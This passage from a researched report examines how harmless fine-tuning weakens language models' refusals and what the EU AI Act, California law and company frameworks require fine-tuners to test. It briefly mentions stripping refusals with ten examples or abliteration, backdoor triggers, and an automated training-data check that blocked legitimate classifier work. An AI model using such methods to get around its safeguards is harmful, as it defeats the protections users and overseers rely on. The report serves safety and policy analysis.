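Developers rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers did their own safety training. They trained the base Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B models to follow instructions, and included safety examples from a pool of about 7,700. For each later fine-tuning task, they chose the 5,000 safety examples most similar to the task data, the 5,000 least similar, or 5,000 at random. They measured similarity by comparing the model's internal activity at the end of each example. The table gives the percentage of answers to harmful requests that an automated judge classed as unsafe,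 before and after fine-tuning on harmless data.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Most similar safety data | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before | 7.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 7B, Alpaca | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| 7B, dialogue summaries | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 |
| 13B, before | 16.7 | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| 13B, Alpaca | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| 13B, dialogue summaries | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 |

The model with the most similar safety data ended up less safe in 15 of 16 comparisons, including the runs with 1,000 safety examples and two harmful fine-tuning sets. But the effect is small compared with the total loss of safety. All three 7B models started at about 7%, and training on Alpaca raised them to between 40% and 45%. Similarity accounts for about five points of that rise, so a supplier that chose the "safe" option would still have lost most of its protection.

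The largest difference in the table, 10.3 points for the 13B model on dialogue summaries, probably overstates the effect on durability. The model with the most similar safety data was about six points less safe before fine-tuning. The starting figures for the similar and dissimilar groups are averages over several tasks, so they can't simply be subtracted, but part of the difference must predate fine-tuning.

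The amount of safety data mattered more. With the whole pool of safety examples, the 7B model's figure after training on Alpaca was 32.3%, lower than with any selection of 5,000. The study is good evidence of a tendency, but it compares groups of models and doesn't measure how accurately similarity would forecast a new model's score.

Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuning service could compare a customer's data with the safety data of several models and offer the model with the least overlap. That could work because the service may hold both datasets. It wouldn't work if the hospital supplier downloaded a model, because the upstream developer has the safety data, the supplier has the clinical notes, and each has good reason to keep its data private. Hsiung and colleagues even recommend that developers keep safety data confidential so that attackers can't imitate it.

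### Limiting drift by choosing the data

*SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) tries to control drift rather than only predict it. The developer supplies a large pool of possible training examples, a small set that represents the task, and a set of reference prompts on which the model's behavior should stay the same. The method then selects the examples that should most improve performance on the task while staying within a fixed "drift budget".

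They define drift, D, as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' answers to the reference prompts. This is a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, and it is zero when they are identical. A known inequality then limits the damage:

average rise in the probability of unwanted answers ≤ √(D/2)

If D is 0.02, unwanted answers can become at most 10 percentage points more likely on average. To reduce that limit to one point, the developer would have to cut D a hundredfold, to 0.0002. Unlike the worst result of a search, the limit is an upper bound, but only for prompts like those in the reference set. If the supplier included requests about weapons but not requests to reveal a patient's records, the limit would not cover privacy.

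D is unknown before training, so the method estimates it with the same kind of quadratic formula that Springer and colleagues use, with F calculated from the reference prompts. This estimate, too, is reliable only for small changes to the weights. The formal limit accounts for the error, but it requires a constant that describes how sharply the model's behaviour can change, and in practice Jung and colleagues choose the drift budget by experiment. They tested the method on coding, medical questions, emotional support and general instructions, and report less drift on the reference behaviours with competitive task performance.

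This could be more useful to the hospital supplier than a forecast, because the supplier could act on the result. It could put a few hundred requests about doses, privacy and self-harm in the reference set, then use the method to choose among its own notes. The supplier would still have to test the finished note-writer, since the estimate might be wrong and the reference set might have gaps.

All these methods need the downstream data as well as the base model, so an upstream developer can't run them before release for future customers whose data it hasn't seen. They are most practical for a company that fine-tunes models on its own servers, where it can examine each customer's data before training. A supplier working alone could use them to reject a bad dataset early.

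## What laws and company practice require to be tested

To forecast how fine-tuning will change a model, you need both the base model and the downstream data, which usually belong to different companies. A law could require either company to test the fine-tuned model. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts duties on both, but at the end of 2026 it did not yet require a firm like the hospital supplier to test its fine-tuned model for safety.

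### Duties on models and duties on systems

The Act distinguishes a model, such as the chat model the supplier downloads, from an AI system, which is the product a company builds around a model. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the law regulates general-purpose models by their capabilities and AI systems by the risks they pose.

The EU AI Act requires a company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to document it for the authorities and tell businesses that build on it what it can and can't do. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also lists a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Developers must evaluate a model for serious dangers only if it has "systemic risk", a class that covers roughly the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took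 more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must carry out adversarial testing, in particular before the model first goes on the market, and the European Commission's *Recital 114* adds that they should keep assessing the risks afterwards.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer can't remove a model from this class by arguing that safeguards keep it from posing systemic risk (European Commission, 2025). Stanford HAI had earlier rejected a similar argument about guardrails.

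The continuing duties cover later versions that the developer makes or has made on its behalf, because the Commission treats them all as one model from the start of pre-training. If OpenAI fine-tunes one of its own systemic-risk models for medicine, its duty to assess that model also covers the fine-tuned version, but it might not cover a version made by an unconnected hospital supplier.

Legal requirements for an AI system depend on its intended use. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists high-risk uses that include scoring exams, sorting job applications, credit scoring and safety components in robot-assisted surgery. The requirements for these systems address bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and vulnerability to attack, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026. The provider must put the finished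 system through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements. The provider therefore can't rely only on the base model's scores, even if the fine-tuning run was short.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The EU's stated reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The dates for the duties on general-purpose models did not change, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe.

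### The one-third threshold

A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model can become the provider of a new model and take on a provider's duties. The Act's preamble recognises that people may fine-tune models "into new models", but the Act does not specify how much change makes a model new. The European Commission tried to settle this in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025.

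Under the guidelines, the company becomes a provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

For many large language models, the guidelines estimate training computation as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore took about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations. A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³.

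| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | Tokens | Operations | How far below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | – |
| Threshold for a modifier | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | – |
| 5,000 clinical notes of 2,000 tokens | 10 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 500,000 times |
| 30,000 clinical notes of 6,000 tokens | 180 million | 8.6 × 10¹⁸ | 28,000 times |

The last row uses the size of Baseten's largest clinical-notes experiment. Both fine-tuning figures assume one pass through the data and are upper estimates for LoRA, which needs fewer operations than full fine-tuning. Five passes over the 10 million tokens would still put the supplier at 1/100,000 of the threshold.

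The parameter count P is the same before and after fine-tuning, so it cancels out, and a company crosses the threshold by training on about a third as many tokens as the original developer used. The Commission chose a relative threshold partly to avoid discouraging people from modifying small models.

If the supplier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The supplier's run on 10 million tokens would be about 70,000 times too small to reach even the lower threshold.

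The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the test, which it calls mainly forward-looking. A company whose modification did meet it would have to document only its own changes and new data. If the original model had systemic risk, the company would also have to evaluate the modified version and notify the Commission. The Commission's guidelines give the reason for this: the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

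That reasoning works less well below the threshold. Although compute may be a fair guide to how much a model has learned, it is a very poor guide to whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples, and abliteration can remove a model's refusals without any training.

The Commission's broader wording might cover some of these cases. Someone who removes the refusals from a highly capable model has arguably changed its systemic risk significantly, even if the edit took almost no computation. But the Commission's FAQ is narrower, saying that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically" when they exceed the one-third threshold. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

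In May 2026, the Commission's website still listed the July 2025 guidelines and no revised version. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a June report from the think tank CERRE, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises model developers, was still drafting guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain and on substantial modification.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August.

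### When the use makes a product high-risk

A company well below the one-third threshold can still become the provider of a high-risk system. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the official text as amended in July 2026, this happens if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
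- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The third route, changing the system's purpose, doesn't require any fine-tuning. Suppose the supplier sells its note-writer only for drafting notes that doctors check, and a hospital connects it to a website where patients ask about their medicines. If that new purpose is high-risk, the hospital could become the provider.

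It is less clear whether the note-writer itself counts as high-risk. The amended definition of a safety component excludes systems meant only to assist users or make a service more efficient, which may describe a program that drafts notes. But some medical software counts as a regulated product in its own right, so the note-writer might still be high-risk even if this exclusion applies. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission opened a consultation on the classification on 19 May 2026.

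If someone turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the amended Article 25 requires the original provider to share technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and to give access for testing and validation, where these are relevant to compliance. This could greatly reduce the work for a downstream company, because it would know which weaknesses to test for first. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

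The hospital supplier downloads a model, which is not yet a system, so the more relevant rule is the one for anyone who supplies a model for a high-risk system. They must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. The Act exempts free and open-source tools and components from this requirement, but not general-purpose models. It is hard to see how the developer of a model with millions of downloads would negotiate with everyone who builds on it.

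Outside high-risk uses, the supplier may get very little information. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with 7.2 × 10²³ operations is at about one-fourteenth of the systemic-risk threshold, so the Act doesn't presume that its developer must evaluate it for systemic risk. If the developer releases it under a qualifying open-source licence, it may not have to provide documentation to downstream companies either. Chae and colleagues found in their study of model cards that voluntary documentation often doesn't provide the missing information.

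Under the transitional rules, a high-risk system that is lawfully on the market before the new duties start can stay there without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. A supplier that retrains its adapters every month produces new weights each time. The EU's guidance on substantial modification will have to address whether such retraining counts as a significant change, since Fraser and colleagues found that even a different random seed can change a model's safety score by several points.

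The July 2026 amendments also allow providers of all AI systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health records, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain harmful biases. The supplier could use such data to check whether its notes describe patients of different ethnic backgrounds differently. This rule does not require such checks.

Another amendment affects the image adapters that Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt counted. From December 2026 the EU bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers general systems if they foreseeably and reproducibly produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. According to the preamble, those safeguards should account for foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant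 technical modification". Lawyers could argue either way about whether 15 minutes of LoRA training on 20 photographs is a significant modification. If it isn't, upstream developers would have good reason to test their models with such adapters before release.

### Codes, state law and company frameworks

Developers of systemic-risk models can show they comply with the EU AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025. Under its safety chapter, they should draw out a model's full capabilities during evaluation, for example by fine-tuning it. Their evaluators should also match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model. This resembles worst-case fine-tuning, but the code doesn't require anyone to test each customer's version.

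California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. The developer must publish a report when it releases such a model or a substantially modified version of one. The law does not apply to the 8-billion-parameter model, which was trained with about 1/140 of the threshold number of operations.

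Company frameworks have taken a similar approach. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists enabling fine-tuning and releasing weights among the changes that can make an earlier safety assessment out of date. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for capability tests on models without safety training, because attackers might steal the weights or get around the safeguards. Both companies wanted to know how dangerous their own models could become, so an ordinary customer's product could start answering half the requests it used to refuse without affecting that assessment.

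### Checks on hosted fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers can inspect the training data, test the adapted model before anyone uses it and withdraw the model later. A developer that releases weights has much less control and may not know that an adapted version exists.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes evaluation steps for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 on its Azure cloud service. By March 2025 the company had added these steps to detect and prevent harmful content in customers' training data and in the fine-tuned models' outputs.

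The output check matters more for catching accidental drift. A data filter for violence or hate would pass harmless datasets such as Alpaca, which can still weaken a model's refusals. Testing the finished model can reveal the change even if no one knows which examples caused it.

The data check can also block legitimate work. Ayala (2025) reported on Microsoft's support forum, in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, that a training job had failed because a check found violent content in the data. The organisation was building a classifier and considered those examples essential. Its existing approval to change the content filters on deployed models did not change the threshold for the training check.

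OpenAI also runs safety tests on its customers' fine-tuned models. In a forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a model based on GPT-4.1 mini had failed these tests. The customer then retrained on an older dataset with the same seed and settings. An earlier model trained on that dataset had passed, but the new model failed. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent the problem. This is one customer's account, but it suggests that a supplier shouldn't treat one approval as permanent.

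Passing a host's check doesn't show that a product is safe for its intended use. A host could easily miss a hidden trigger, such as the three words Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to respond to. A general test for violence, hate or self-harm is also unlikely to detect a wrong dose in a clinical note. The host could add medical tests, but it would need to know that the customer was building a medical product and which mistakes mattered most.

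Hosting may also affect who is legally responsible. In a footnote to its guidelines, the European Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified a model, and gives fine-tuning through an online service as an example. If the developer keeps the weights and runs the training, a customer's version could count as the developer's own modification. The developer's continuing duties would then cover that version, giving the developer a strong reason to test every version it hosts.

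### Who should do the testing

Companies disputed this division of responsibility before the Act was final. LexisNexis' *How the EU’s rules on AI models will ripple down* reports that European companies had heard throughout the negotiations that the model rules would apply only to developers such as OpenAI and Mistral. A passage extending the duties to anyone who alters a model, in proportion to the change, was then added in late technical meetings. The one-third threshold largely restores what the companies had expected. The Commission defends it as letting the vast majority of developers build on existing models without an excessive burden.

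Upstream developers have the specialists to test for dangers such as a model helping someone make a pathogen, and one such test can serve thousands of products. Small companies might also give up on useful products, or use a large company's hosted service instead, if they had to meet the duties of a major AI developer for each fine-tuning run.

But only downstream companies have the finished product, and knowledge of it is often divided among them. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes fine-tuners from integrators, who build models into products, and from deployers, who use those products. In the hospital example, the supplier fine-tunes the model and builds it into a product, but only the hospital knows whether its staff read the notes before signing them.

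The cost depends heavily on the kind of test. If the supplier sent 440 harmful requests to each of its forty hospital models, an automated judge could grade the 17,600 answers cheaply. A clinician checking the same number of answers for medical mistakes, at two minutes each, would need nearly 590 hours. A small firm could reasonably afford to run the automated test on every version and have clinicians read a sample of answers, concentrating on the requests where a mistake would do the most harm.

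Upstream developers could lower that cost by publishing their test questions, grading instructions and known weaknesses, at least where this would not help attackers. The amended Article 25 requires some of this help for high-risk systems, and the AI Office may draft voluntary contract terms for some of the companies involved.

The largest gap remains products that are neither high-risk nor above the one-third threshold. The booking-support models that Choudhari and Singh trained would probably be in this group, although they lost most of their refusals and some leaked personal details. Data-protection law would still apply to the leaks, but the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and high-risk systems would not require the company to compare the model's safety before and after fine-tuning.
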